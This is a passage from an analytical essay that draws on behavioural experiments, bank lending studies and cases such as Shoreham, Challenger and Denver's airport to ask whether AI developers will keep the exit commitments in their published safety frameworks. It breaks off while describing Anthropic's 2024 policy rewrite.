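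The broker required traders to set two limits on every position, a loss and a gain at which it would close the position automatically. Traders could move a limit as often as they liked until the price reached it, and they could also close the position by hand.

Forty-six percent of traders usually planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they hoped for, 32 percent usually planned the reverse, and 22 percent usually left the two limits equal, as they were by default. Their most common response was to push the loss limit further away when a position was losing money, and to sell before the price reached the gain limit when it was making money. At the start, the median position had a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, after adjusting for borrowing. By the end, the loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

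Traders closed 46 percent of positions without revising either limit, although they closed some of these early by hand. Heimer and colleagues think news is unlikely to explain much of the revising, because most positions were open so briefly. They also cite evidence that active retail traders in this market lose money on average. Holding on to a losing position therefore looks much like escalation of commitment, even if no one can tell whether it was a mistake in any single case.

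The traders knew from the start that they could move their limits, so they may never have taken them seriously. Heimer and colleagues therefore ran a series of experiments with 2,621 people. In the main one, 295 participants could bet 50 cents on a fair gamble that either doubled the money or lost it. Some could bet only once, while others could bet many times and stop whenever they liked. A third group could also bet many times, but first had to set loss and gain limits that they could not change.

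More than 80 percent of these fixed plans involved stopping earlier after losses than after gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the average loss limit. People who played the same series without fixed limits were instead more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

An invented game of up to three one-dollar coin flips shows what is at stake in the difference. A player who stops on falling a dollar behind, and otherwise plays on, has these chances:

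- lose $1: 5 in 8
- win $1: 2 in 8
- win $3: 1 in 8

The opposite strategy is to stop once a dollar ahead and otherwise keep playing, which gives a 5 in 8 chance of winning $1 and a 1 in 8 chance of losing $3. Both strategies break even on average, but only stopping once a dollar behind limits the loss to a dollar. Heimer and colleagues use prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, to explain why people switch from that strategy to the opposite one. People give too much weight to a small chance of a large gain, which makes the plan to stop when behind attractive. Once behind, they become more willing to gamble to get back to where they started.

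In another version of the experiment, participants stated their limits but could keep gambling after reaching them. Most departed from their plans, much as people did who had no way to commit themselves. Yet they were as willing to start gambling as people whose limits were binding. Heimer and colleagues conclude that people may overestimate how well they will keep to a non-binding limit, and that such a limit can lead them to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

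The movable limit encouraged people to start but did little to make them stop, so a precommitment can do harm without any self-justification. A safety framework could similarly lead a developer, investors or regulators to accept a programme because the framework seems to cap the danger. If the developer later moves the threshold, those who accepted the programme will have accepted more risk than they intended. The framework would then have added to the danger even if it did not affect the decision at the threshold.

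Findings about traders may not apply to companies. A trader can move a limit in seconds without telling anyone, while a developer that changes a published framework has to expect questions. Other experiments have tested whether publicity makes limits harder to abandon. On the other hand, traders lose their own money, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Participants in the coin-flip game broke their own plans, but their behavior doesn't meet the strict definition of escalation, because a player who continues loses no money on average.

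### What separated the rules that worked from the rules that did not?

The clearest difference is between limits people could override and limits they could not, partly because participants with binding limits could not exceed them. The more informative result is that limits people could override achieved little, even though the people who set them seem to have expected them to work.

The traders moved their limits even though nobody could dispute whether a price had reached them. So it won't be enough for AI developers to define their thresholds more precisely if they can still change them as a model approaches. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger's experiment suggests that ambiguity could make the problem worse. No experiment has tested the combination that AI developers face, an ambiguous signal and a rule they can revise.

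The results of Boulding and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues conflict on who should set the rule, but the evidence is more consistent on who should apply it. Bringing in a new decision maker worked best with the executives, groups that planned to think like newcomers restrained their spending, and binding limits took the last decision away from the gambler. In each case, the person who made the first choice had less influence over the later one, or at least tried to set the first choice aside.

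None of these experiments found that people persisted longer because they had a rule. This is weak evidence against the idea that a promise to stop makes a developer more determined to continue. Although participants in Hamburg had to justify their strategy, nobody in any of the experiments had a reputation that depended on having written a good rule. An AI executive who has spent two years telling the public that a framework makes the company safe is more invested in that framework than a participant who typed in a loss limit is in that limit.

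Small stakes are a weakness of the laboratory work. The Hamburg participants received eight euros for taking part, and the gamblers bet 50 cents at a time. Larger sums might make people more careful, or give them more to defend. The traders' behavior is some evidence that real money doesn't solve the problem, since they abandoned their plans while using leverage that made their median position 100 times their own money.

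How much people lose by obeying the rule may matter more than the size of the stakes. The Hamburg participants lost nothing by switching strategies, and a gambler who stopped kept whatever money was left. A developer that pauses may lose customers and staff and fall behind its competitors, so the experiments probably make exit rules look more effective than they would be at an AI company.

The experiments are short, however. When someone breaks a plan made half an hour earlier, and little has changed except the score, it is fair to suspect a lapse of discipline. A developer that changes its rule after two years may have lapsed in the same way, but it may also have learned that the rule was wrong.

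## Does making a commitment public make it harder to abandon?

The currency traders who moved their loss limits could do so without anyone noticing. An AI developer publishes its limits, and people generally find it harder to go back on something they have said in front of others. But a developer that promises to stop under certain conditions also tells investors, customers and recruits that it will keep building better models. Publicity could make either promise harder to abandon.

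### Putting a judgement on record

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) reports the classic experiment. The researchers asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but on 24 of the 36 trials, other people all appeared to pick the same wrong line before the student answered. Some students heard these answers from accomplices in the room. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and saw the supposed answers as lights, which the experimenters controlled.

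Some students recorded their own judgement before learning what the others had chosen. The table gives the average number of times students then went along with the wrong answer.

| What the student did with the first judgement | Face to face | Behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not write it down | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on a pad and erased it after answering | not tested | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet and later threw the sheet away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
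| Signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing the judgement on paper cut the errors by about three-quarters. Signing the paper and handing it in did not reduce them further. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt somebody might see their answers, whereas students with the erasable pad knew nobody would. If so, a written safety rule that colleagues can read might bind a company's managers almost as well as a published one. However, each group had only 11 to 13 students, and they were defending judgements they had made only a few seconds earlier.

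The students' first judgements were also nearly always right, so they were right to stick to them. The experiment shows that putting a position on record helps people hold on to it under pressure, but the position could just as well be a bad one. A chief executive who has told reporters that the next model will be safe, for example, might find it harder to change that judgement even if it is wrong.

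Two other results are relevant to how a safety rule might weaken. In one version, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students in this version went along with the wrong answer an average of 12.47 times, about twice as often as students who answered under the same conditions without a prize, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. The staff of an AI company have a much larger shared stake than these students had. Students who began by judging the lines from memory, which was harder, also made more errors over the whole session than students who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard thought that people who had given in once found it easier to give in again.

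Brockner, Shaw and Rubin came closer to testing a public exit rule in 1979. Their participants could keep investing money in the hope of winning a jackpot. Some first told the experimenter the most they would invest, others set a limit but kept it to themselves, and the rest set none. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that people who have to justify themselves to others escalate less. The experiment also varied whether spending continued automatically or only when participants chose to go on, and they invested more when it was automatic. An AI development programme is closer to the automatic condition, since it usually continues unless somebody stops it. Nobody in the laboratory stood to lose if a participant kept to an announced limit, whereas a developer's investors might lose if the developer kept to its own.

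Publicity also affects who makes a promise. *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices* (Exley and Naecker, 2016) reports a field experiment in which people could agree to give up money if they failed to follow through on an action. Significantly more people agreed when their choice was public. Exley and Naecker attribute this to a wish to signal something to others, whereas earlier researchers had usually assumed that people restrict their own options to guard against future weakness. A developer might likewise publish a framework to look responsible, without expecting ever to need it. Such a promise could still bind the company later, but it would be weaker evidence of the company's intentions.

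### Audiences that push people to continue

Fox and Staw's 1979 experiment is the usual evidence that exposure makes escalation worse. *Factors Affecting Entrapment Bias* (Karavanov, 2006) describes its design. Business students played executives allocating funds. The researchers told some that their job as vice president was temporary and others that it was permanent. Half learned that the board of directors disliked their first funding decision, and half that the board was pleased with it. When their funding policy then went badly, students who had a temporary job and a board that disliked their first decision were the most likely to put more money into it.

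For the students in the experiment, giving up would have meant admitting that the board had been right while the board was deciding whether to keep them. An AI executive who overruled colleagues to start an expensive training run could be in a similar position. But every student had a board, so the experiment compared a threatening audience with a friendly one. It can't show that people escalate more in public than in private.

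Staw and Hoang's 1995 study of professional basketball has the same limitation. Teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early and paid more, even after allowing for how well the players performed. Karavanov suggests that coaches had to answer to owners, fans and the media. That is plausible, but a coach might also keep playing an expensive player who had drawn no public attention.

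In *Face-saving and entrapment*, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) varied how many people watched participants invest in pursuit of a goal they were unlikely to reach. Some were watched only by the experimenter, and others also by two observers. Participants whose instructions praised bold investment invested more than twice as much as those whose instructions praised caution. The instructions had more influence on socially anxious people with the larger audience than on less anxious people with the smaller one. Because these groups differed in both audience size and social anxiety, the comparison can't isolate the effect of audience size.

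In the second experiment, participants who had to plot their mounting costs on a chart stopped sooner, and some explained that they "thought that it would look good to quit". Brockner and colleagues conclude that people persist or quit depending on which will make them look better. If so, an audience would make people more likely to do whatever they think it admires.

A 1982 experiment by Brockner, Rubin, Fine and colleagues supports this view. As Karavanov recounts, participants in a simulated petrol queue had to decide how long to keep waiting. Some believed that experts in decision making were evaluating them on, among other things, whether they were spending their money wisely. Others believed that the observers only wanted to watch the procedure. Participants who worried more about how they looked became less entrapped than those who worried less when the experts were watching, but more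 entrapped when the other observers were. Both effects appeared only when the audience arrived late, after participants had already invested a good deal.

What an AI developer's audience wants may matter more than whether there is an audience. Dorison and colleagues' participants had a higher opinion of an executive who finished a doomed product than of one who cut the company's losses. If executives expect the general public to judge them that way, publicity will give them a reason to continue. It may instead give them a reason to stop if they expect to answer to safety researchers. These opposing pressures could also explain why Sleesman and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis found that public evaluation had little effect on average, although the effect may simply be small regardless of the audience.

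An audience's reaction can also change the next decision. In a 1968 experiment by Brown, also described by Karavanov, participants in a trucking game had to pay high tolls to an opponent who was secretly working with the experimenter. A supposed audience then told some of them that they had looked weak. When these participants gained control of the tolls, they were much more likely to retaliate than those the audience had praised, and they gave up money to do it. If commentators treated a developer's first safety pause as a defeat by its rivals, its leaders might be less willing to pause again.

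The theory of face-saving has also had failures. Karavanov tested it on 236 communication students, varying whether they acted on behalf of other people and whether they would have to report their actions. The theory predicts that people more concerned with image will become more entrapped, but students more concerned with their own image did not, and those more concerned with other people's image were less entrapped. Embarrassment is therefore an uncertain basis for predicting whether an AI company will find a public commitment harder or easier to abandon.

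### Answering for the result or for the decision

Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of accountability to an audience: outcome accountability, where people must answer for how things turned out, and process accountability, where they must explain how they reached their decision, whatever the result. In Simonson and Staw's 1992 experiment, process accountability reduced escalation and outcome accountability tended to increase it. The explanation is that people judged on the result have already failed if the project stops now, so they can only hope to rescue it, while people judged on the decision can defend a well-reasoned choice to stop.

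Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to reproduce either effect, so the distinction can't rest on that experiment, but it has some support from elsewhere. In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to answer to others makes people think more self-critically only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. The audience should be well informed, want accuracy, care about the process, and have a legitimate reason to ask. People also shouldn't know the audience's opinion, because they tend to tell it what it wants to hear if they do. People who learn of the audience after committing themselves tend to focus on defending what they have done.

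A published framework meets only some of these conditions. A developer knows in advance that outsiders, some of them knowledgeable, will ask how it assessed a model. But by the time it does the assessment, it has usually committed itself to the programme, and it knows roughly what its investors and critics each hope to hear.

Moser, Wolff and Soucek, in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, studied how process accountability works over time. Their participants played a manager mentoring a trainee through a 22-month programme. At each of eight stages, they could read reports, most of them negative, before deciding whether to keep the trainee. The researchers told some participants that they would later have to explain the quality of their decisions to a committee of experts. The analysis covered 76 students.

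Process accountability did more to make people give up on the trainee at later stages than at earlier ones. Moser and colleagues explain that a careful decision requires information, and the manager has to keep the trainee while collecting it. However, the longer people searched, the less accountability did to keep their search even-handed. An AI developer that orders more evaluations to justify its decision could have the same problem.

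Accountability can distort the evidence people present. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Holding them accountable could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An evaluation team that reports to a product manager may have similar reasons to emphasise findings the manager will accept.

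It also isn't clear that judging people only on their process is best. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports a forecasting experiment in which process accountability helped people share knowledge, but forecasters accountable for both process and results were more accurate than those accountable for process alone. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, however, while a developer that releases a dangerous model may not. If a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, then 99 times out of 100 an audience that looks only at results will see no catastrophe and conclude that the developer was right to go ahead. The same audience would conclude that a developer that paused was wrong, because it would see the lost revenue but not the catastrophe that the pause might have prevented.

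### What happens to leaders who break public threats?

Governments also make public promises with conditions attached. Political scientists who study these promises use the term "audience costs" for the support that leaders lose at home when they make a threat and fail to carry it out.

Michael Tomz measured these costs in a survey experiment published in 2007. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to drive out the invaders, but sent no troops when the invasion continued. The outcome abroad was the same, but disapproval was 16 percentage points higher when the president had made the threat. Many of those who disapproved worried about America's reputation.

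On this evidence, a public if-then commitment gives whoever makes it more to lose by not acting. Scott Sagan saw a danger in this, and argued in a 2000 article that the United States should not threaten nuclear retaliation against chemical or biological attacks. Such a threat might deter some attacks, but if it failed, a president might feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect the country's credibility, even without another good reason to use them. Sagan called this the commitment trap.

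For a safety framework, the same trap would push a company towards stopping. A developer could escalate its commitment to the rule by pausing only because it had said it would, even after learning that the pause would protect nobody. Most people who worry about AI companies worry more that a company will carry on when it should stop, so they might welcome this trap if it is strong enough to hold a company.

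Past cases suggest that making a commitment public often doesn't make it harder to abandon. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of grave consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. Iraq set fire to the oil fields, and the United States did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Bush had privately decided against using. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a major chemical attack there the following year, he prepared a strike but then accepted an agreement for Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons. Bush could back away because his threat was vague, and Obama because he found an alternative he could defend. An AI company could abandon a public commitment in either way.

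The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen great-power crises and found little sign that audience costs had decided them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders rarely make threats as explicit as those in the experiments, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it is consistent. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that part of the disapproval in the experiments comes from people who would have disliked the threat whether or not the president carried it out.

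In a 2012 experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, people judged a president who backed down less harshly if the president said that new information had made it the right decision. That response is reasonable, since leaders should change course when the facts change. But it also means that a developer can reduce criticism for loosening a rule by saying that it has learned something new. Outsiders without access to the company's evaluations will have trouble telling whether it has.

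A threat to go to war is the opposite of a promise to stop, so a closer parallel is a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. Jack Levy and colleagues tested this in 2015 and found that people disapprove of that inconsistency too. However, voters can't see whether a model has crossed a capability threshold the way they can see that troops have crossed a border.

### Which promise would publicity strengthen?

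A public promise binds a company to the extent that somebody notices when the company breaks it, cares, and can do something about it. All three conditions are more likely to hold for the promise to keep developing than for the promise to stop.

Customers know at once when a company misses a launch date or falls behind a rival's model. They can switch to a competitor, and investors can refuse the next round of funding. If a company interprets a borderline evaluation generously, outsiders may never hear of it. Those who do, such as safety researchers and journalists, can mostly only criticize the company. Employees can do more, because the company needs them and some of them know what the evaluations showed. But they also don't want to let their colleagues down, and many own shares in the company.

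Every product announcement, hiring drive and funding round also renews the company's promise to continue, while executives may seldom have reason to mention the policy that contains its promise to stop. If the company's stated mission is to build safe AI, a pause can also look like an admission of failure.

The conflict changes the earlier calculation of when it is in a developer's interest to declare a model dangerous. There, the developer lost 6 by declaring and 10 from an incident, so it declared only if it put the chance of danger above 0.6. A penalty of 5 for silence lowered that cut-off to 0.4. Publishing the rule could create that penalty. But if the developer has also publicly tied its reputation to the model, a public declaration would embarrass it in front of its investors. If that adds 3 to the loss from declaring, the cut-off rises back to 9/15, or 0.6, the same as without publication.

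If outsiders would discover only one in five failures to declare, the expected penalty falls from 5 to 1. The cut-off is then 9/11, or about 0.82, and the developer is less willing to admit the danger than if it had said nothing in public about the rule or the model. Publicity makes the developer more willing to admit the danger only when it increases the loss from silence by a larger proportion than the loss from speaking up.

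Publicity is most likely to make a commitment harder to abandon when the threshold is clear, outside experts can see the test results, and the company has not yet announced the model. It is most likely to backfire late in a project, when the public knows about the launch but not the evidence of danger. This fits Williams and Freund's doubt that Anthropic would have paused, despite the reputational pressure created by its old commitment.

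A direct test would compare published safety rules with similar unpublished ones, and see which ones companies kept when doing so meant holding back a valuable model. Outsiders rarely learn about the unpublished rules, and even a researcher with full access would have to allow for the possibility that companies publish the rules they already expect to keep.

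## What happened when organisations wrote exit rules into their procedures?

Banks have long used procedures that resemble safety frameworks. An employee rates how risky a loan has become, and a bad enough rating obliges the bank to do something the employee may not want. Banks record these ratings and eventually learn which borrowers failed to repay, so researchers can see more of what happened than they can at an AI company.

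### A bank that stepped in when loans looked risky

*Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) is a study of a bank's business lending decisions. Once a loan officer had put a borrower in a riskier class, the bank monitored the officer's decisions more closely or gave the loan to a different decision-maker. The bank did this to keep officers from lending more and more to a failing business because they had backed it before.

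The procedure partly worked. Closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. But some officers resisted downgrading their borrowers when a downgrade would make the bank intervene, and escalated their commitment to those borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance.

The rule therefore changed the ratings as well as the loans. It gave officers a reason to make the ratings less accurate, even though the bank needed accurate ratings to find the borrowers in trouble.

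Suppose a bank has 100 borrowers in trouble and, without the rule, would lose $1 million on each, or $100 million in all. With the rule, it would lose $0.6 million on each borrower the officer downgrades, but $1.5 million on each one the officer protects, because the officer keeps lending.

- If officers protect 20 borrowers, the bank loses 80 × 0.6 + 20 × 1.5 = $78 million.
- If they protect 50, it loses 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.5 = $105 million.

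The rule does more harm than good once officers protect about 45 of the 100. Yet anyone who looked only at the downgraded borrowers would see losses fall by 40 percent in both cases. A list of AI models that developers declared dangerous could be just as misleading, because it would leave out any they should have declared but didn't.

The bank's officers may have been defending their earlier judgement, but they may also have disliked supervision, wanted to keep a client, or expected the business to recover. Lending more to a struggling company sometimes saves it. The bank also didn't choose at random which loans to monitor, so some of the difference between monitored and unmonitored loans could be due to differences between the borrowers rather than the rule.

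Credit-rating agencies show a similar reluctance, and it is harder to explain as attachment to an old decision. These agencies grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debts, and some loan contracts raise a company's interest rate if its grade falls. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) measures how much a downgrade would cost each borrower and whether the agency then downgrades it. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in that cost lowers the chance of a downgrade by about 0.67 percentage points a quarter, from an average of roughly 2.6 percent. The pattern also appears when the same loan is compared at different times.

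The finding looks more like the earlier calculation, in which a developer becomes less willing to declare a model dangerous as it stands to lose more by doing so. An agency might want to defend its original grade, but it is hard to see why that wish would grow with the borrower's interest rate. The finding holds even though the agency's client pays the extra interest, much as an evaluation team's colleagues would bear most of the losses from a delayed model.

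A precise formula does not prevent avoidance either. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. A formula rated the applicants using only facts and figures, not the loan officer's opinion. Officers whose incentives depended on the volume of loans they made still manipulated the ratings. Berg and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that when an application fell short of the cut-off, officers re-entered it with different figures until it passed. They also found that applications that had taken more attempts were more likely to end in default.

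An AI developer can also rerun an evaluation with different prompts or a different scoring method. If staff rerun only the tests that give unwelcome results, the final result will be too reassuring even if each test is sound.

### What changed when the bankers left

A change of senior managers, like a change of loan officer, can affect how a bank handles problem loans. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years to see what happened to problem loans after senior managers left. They looked at provisions, which are sums a bank sets aside for loans it doubts it will recover, and write-offs, which are loans it accepts it has lost.

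Executive turnover predicted provisions and write-offs, but they did not predict turnover, which counts against the idea that banks were simply dismissing executives after admitting to large losses. These findings are some of the best field evidence for self-justification, because they come from many banks, including successful ones, and because the people who had made the loans were slower to give up on them than their successors.

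But a newcomer has other reasons to announce bad news early. The losses still look like the predecessor's fault, and later results will look better by comparison. A board that privately suspects trouble may also replace an executive before the losses appear in the accounts, so turnover would come first even if the hidden losses had caused it. Staw and colleagues' results can't fully separate these explanations from self-justification.

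Expecting a successor can make people more honest even before they leave. One large multinational bank moved its loan officers to new borrowers every three years. As the move approached, officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news, presumably because the next officer would soon discover anything they had hidden. This can happen even if officers feel no differently about the original loan.

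*Vicarious Entrapment* finds that new decision-makers also escalate their commitment to an earlier decision when they feel a psychological connection to the person who made it. According to the paper, such connections undermine the most widely accepted remedy for escalation, which is to hand the decision to someone new.

Close ties to a borrower may have a similar effect. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* compares small Texas banks from 1994 to 2002 and reports more escalation in smaller counties, where lenders are more likely to know their customers well. A new executive at an AI company might therefore do little to curb escalation if they are a longtime colleague who owns equity and shares the founders' sense of mission.

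### Checkpoints in product development

Many manufacturers write exit rules into a "stage-gate" process, in which a project has to pass a review before it gets money for its next stage. The company commits only a little at the start and can stop the project at any review. *Stage-Gate Escalation* describes three ways commitment to projects still escalated under this process at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker.

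At the early gates, nobody knew enough about a new phone's prospects to show that its business case was wrong. Better information arrived later, but by then staff were concentrating on finishing the phone and were less inclined to update the business case. When somebody did revise a business case downwards, the company gave the project more attention, which seemed to make it less likely that the project would be stopped.

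The last observation is the most troubling for safety frameworks. After a worrying evaluation, an AI developer could likewise bring in senior staff, extra engineers and a plan to fix the problem, which could make the model harder to cancel than it was before the warning. A rescue effort isn't necessarily a mistake, and one phone maker's experience can't establish how often this happens.

Klingebiel and Rammer (2021), in *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation*, compared firms that abandon some products during development with firms that don't. The firms that abandon products ran more projects and a wider variety of them, tended to make funding decisions in sequence, had managers in charge of the whole portfolio, and rewarded staff for abandoning projects efficiently. Klingebiel and Rammer suggest that having other projects makes it easier to move resources and harder to overlook what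 else the money could fund. The two groups may also differ in ways the comparison missed. Still, a developer that puts most of its computing power into one flagship model lacks the advantage of a varied portfolio.

Gates can also stop the wrong projects. *Get fat fast* considers projects whose workload managers usually underestimate at the start, as often happens with software. If a company invests little until such a project has proved itself, the small team falls behind, misses its first gate and looks like a failure, even though it might have succeeded with more staff. The number of projects a company cancels is therefore as poor a measure of its judgement as the number it completes.

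### Shoreham: when stopping threatened the company

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York, at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and the company gave up the plant without putting it into operation. In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) used the plant's history to study how the causes of escalation change as a project grows.

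The company started the project because it expected demand for electricity to grow and nuclear power to be cheap. As costs rose, its executives had past decisions and public assurances to defend. By the 1980s the plant had absorbed so much money that the company's survival was at stake. A utility recovers the cost of a plant through its customers' bills, and it couldn't count on charging them for one that never ran. A new chief executive with no attachment to the original decision would have faced the same problem.

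The rule blocking the company came from an outside regulator, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the commission required an adequate emergency plan for the area around a plant before it would license full operation. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate that part of Long Island and refused to take part in any plan. New York's governor supported the county.

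Instead of stopping, the company wrote its own evacuation plan for its employees to carry out. In 1987 the Commission changed its rule so that it could consider a utility's plan when local governments refused to cooperate, and in 1989 it granted the licence. But by then the company had agreed to hand the plant to New York State for one dollar. In return, the state supported increases in electricity prices that would keep the company solvent.

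The emergency-planning rule delayed the Shoreham plant for years and gave its opponents time to bargain, but it didn't make the company quit. That happened when someone else agreed to bear part of the cost. The regulator, which had no investment in Shoreham, loosened the rule once the finished plant was standing idle. That may have been sensible or a concession to money already spent, and people on Long Island disagreed.

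AI developers could end up in a similar position if they borrow heavily to build data centres and rely on revenue from the next model to repay the debt. A pause that would have been an ordinary setback when they wrote the safety rule could then threaten their survival.

### Challenger: a limit waived flight by flight

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. From 1981 onwards, some rings came back from flights eroded. Engineers tested how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded there was a margin of safety.

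In the summer of 1985, engineers found that hot gas on an April flight had burned through a sealing ring in one of the shuttle's boosters and damaged its backup. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, responded with an exit rule called a launch constraint. Under this rule, the shuttle should not fly until engineers had solved the problem or somebody had formally justified an exception. The manager of the booster project could grant exceptions, and he did so for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's fatal flight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

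The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Marshall's managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers then overruled their engineers. On 28 January 1986, in colder weather than on any earlier launch, a booster joint leaked and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

After years of work on NASA's records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed official procedure rather than knowingly broken a safety rule under pressure. The procedure allowed waivers, and each came with a technical argument. Every shuttle that returned safely with damaged O-rings made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, which can happen without anyone defending an old mistake.

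Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, explained that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint. One ring had eroded only a third of the way through, and engineers had treated this as a safety factor of three. A developer whose safeguards fail in some tests could make the same error by pointing out that none of the failures has yet caused harm.

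*On the Edge* records that Marshall had also cut its quality control staff from 615 to 88, which left fewer people whose job was to object. It adds that safety rules cover known dangers and past lessons. Erosion was a known danger by 1985, but the engineers who worried about cold had little data, and their opponents used the gaps in it to argue against them. A capability threshold has the same weakness, because whoever sets it has to guess which dangerous abilities will appear first.

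### Denver: how a city got out

Denver International Airport is an unusual case because researchers have studied both how the city got into a failing plan and how it abandoned it. Denver broke ground in late 1989 and planned to open the airport by the autumn of 1993. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, the original design had no airport-wide baggage system because the planners left baggage to the airlines. In 1992, little more than a year and a half before the planned opening, the city ordered an automated network of computer-controlled carts for about $190 million. Several companies had already indicated that nobody could build such a system in time.

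The contractor agreed to try if the city met certain conditions. One was that nobody could change the design after set dates, which was meant to protect the schedule. City officials could waive these dates, and they did so when airlines made a series of requests for changes. As with the shuttle's launch constraint, each request looked reasonable.

The city postponed the opening several times. In the spring of 1994 it invited reporters to a test, where they saw the carts crush suitcases and scatter clothes. By then each day of delay was costing about $1 million, and lenders were losing confidence in the airport's bonds. The mayor hired a German consulting firm to examine the system, and in August the city announced it would build a conventional one, with tugs and carts, for about $50 million. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. A smaller version of the automated system served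 one airline until 2005.

Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil (2000) divide the city's retreat into four steps: it recognised the problem, re-examined its plan, looked for alternatives and carried out an exit. Public embarrassment and mounting costs started this process, not a rule written in advance. The consultants gave officials an independent reason to change course.

Denver could also give up the baggage system without giving up the airport. Officials could present the switch to a conventional system as a way to open the airport at last, whereas Long Island Lighting had nothing to offer its investors in place of Shoreham. AI developers may find it easier to withhold one dangerous feature, or to release a model to fewer customers, than to cancel the model. But these partial measures are enough only if they remove the danger, and they don't protect the model's weights from theft.

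### How similar are these rules to a safety framework?

Shoreham, Challenger and Denver became famous because they went badly. Researchers studying escalation choose such cases, and *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, also describes a Californian child-support system whose estimated cost rose from $75.5 million to $260 million. It doesn't compare these cases with projects that looked just as bad halfway through but succeeded. NASA also granted many waivers that are now largely forgotten because the shuttles returned safely. The cases can therefore show how an exit rule fails, but they can't show how often exit rules fail.

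Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the record. The engineers' warning about cold looks decisive now, but on the night it was one disputed judgement based on a handful of flights. Even specialists have trouble defining failure. *Escalation of Commitment Behaviour* (Rice, 2010) reviewed the research on escalation and concluded that it lacked adequate definitions of success, failure and commitment. Nobody knows what would have happened without the rules. Shoreham might have opened in 1984, and NASA might have flown with worse damage sooner.

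The bank studies deserve more weight, because they cover many ordinary decisions, good and bad. They also come closest to how a framework works. Under both bank rules and frameworks, someone inside the organisation classifies a risk, the classification triggers a costly response, and the people who would bear the cost can influence the classification. The evidence suggests that bankers learned how to keep the rule from applying to them. None of it suggests that announcing the rule made them more attached to their loans.

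Frameworks also share the shuttle programme's problem of repeated exceptions. A developer releases several models a year, and each release that causes no visible harm makes the next generous reading of an evaluation easier to defend. AI companies have had many opportunities to form this habit, though what they decided when their models neared a threshold is a separate question.

In other respects, a framework is weaker than the rules at these organisations. The bank could reassign a loan from its officer to someone with less at stake, while the executives who apply a framework are usually also responsible for the development programme. Long Island Lighting needed a licence from a regulator and faced a state government that could bargain with it. But most framework commitments are voluntary, and the company that made them can change them.

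A framework's main advantage over these exit rules is that it is published. Anybody can read an AI developer's thresholds and ask about them, whereas NASA's launch constraint was so obscure that the officials approving the launch hadn't heard of it. Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence, though, and they may never get the correction that banks get when a borrower whom an officer has protected eventually misses a payment, because a model that a developer has wrongly classed as safe may do no harm for years.

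## How have companies changed their commitments over time?

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. At least six other developers have revised their frameworks, and companies have weakened most of the commitments they changed.

A company might weaken a safety rule because it is escalating its commitment to its development programme and the rule restricts that programme. It might instead have discovered that the rule was a bad one, or be trying to keep up with competitors. The wording of a revision doesn't show which explanation is right, but its timing and the company's stated reasons offer clues. Escalation is more plausible when a company relaxes a rule shortly before the rule would have constrained it and can't point to new evidence for the change.

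### Anthropic's first rewrite

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its safeguards. It replaced that policy in October 2024. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company described the new version as more flexible and said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

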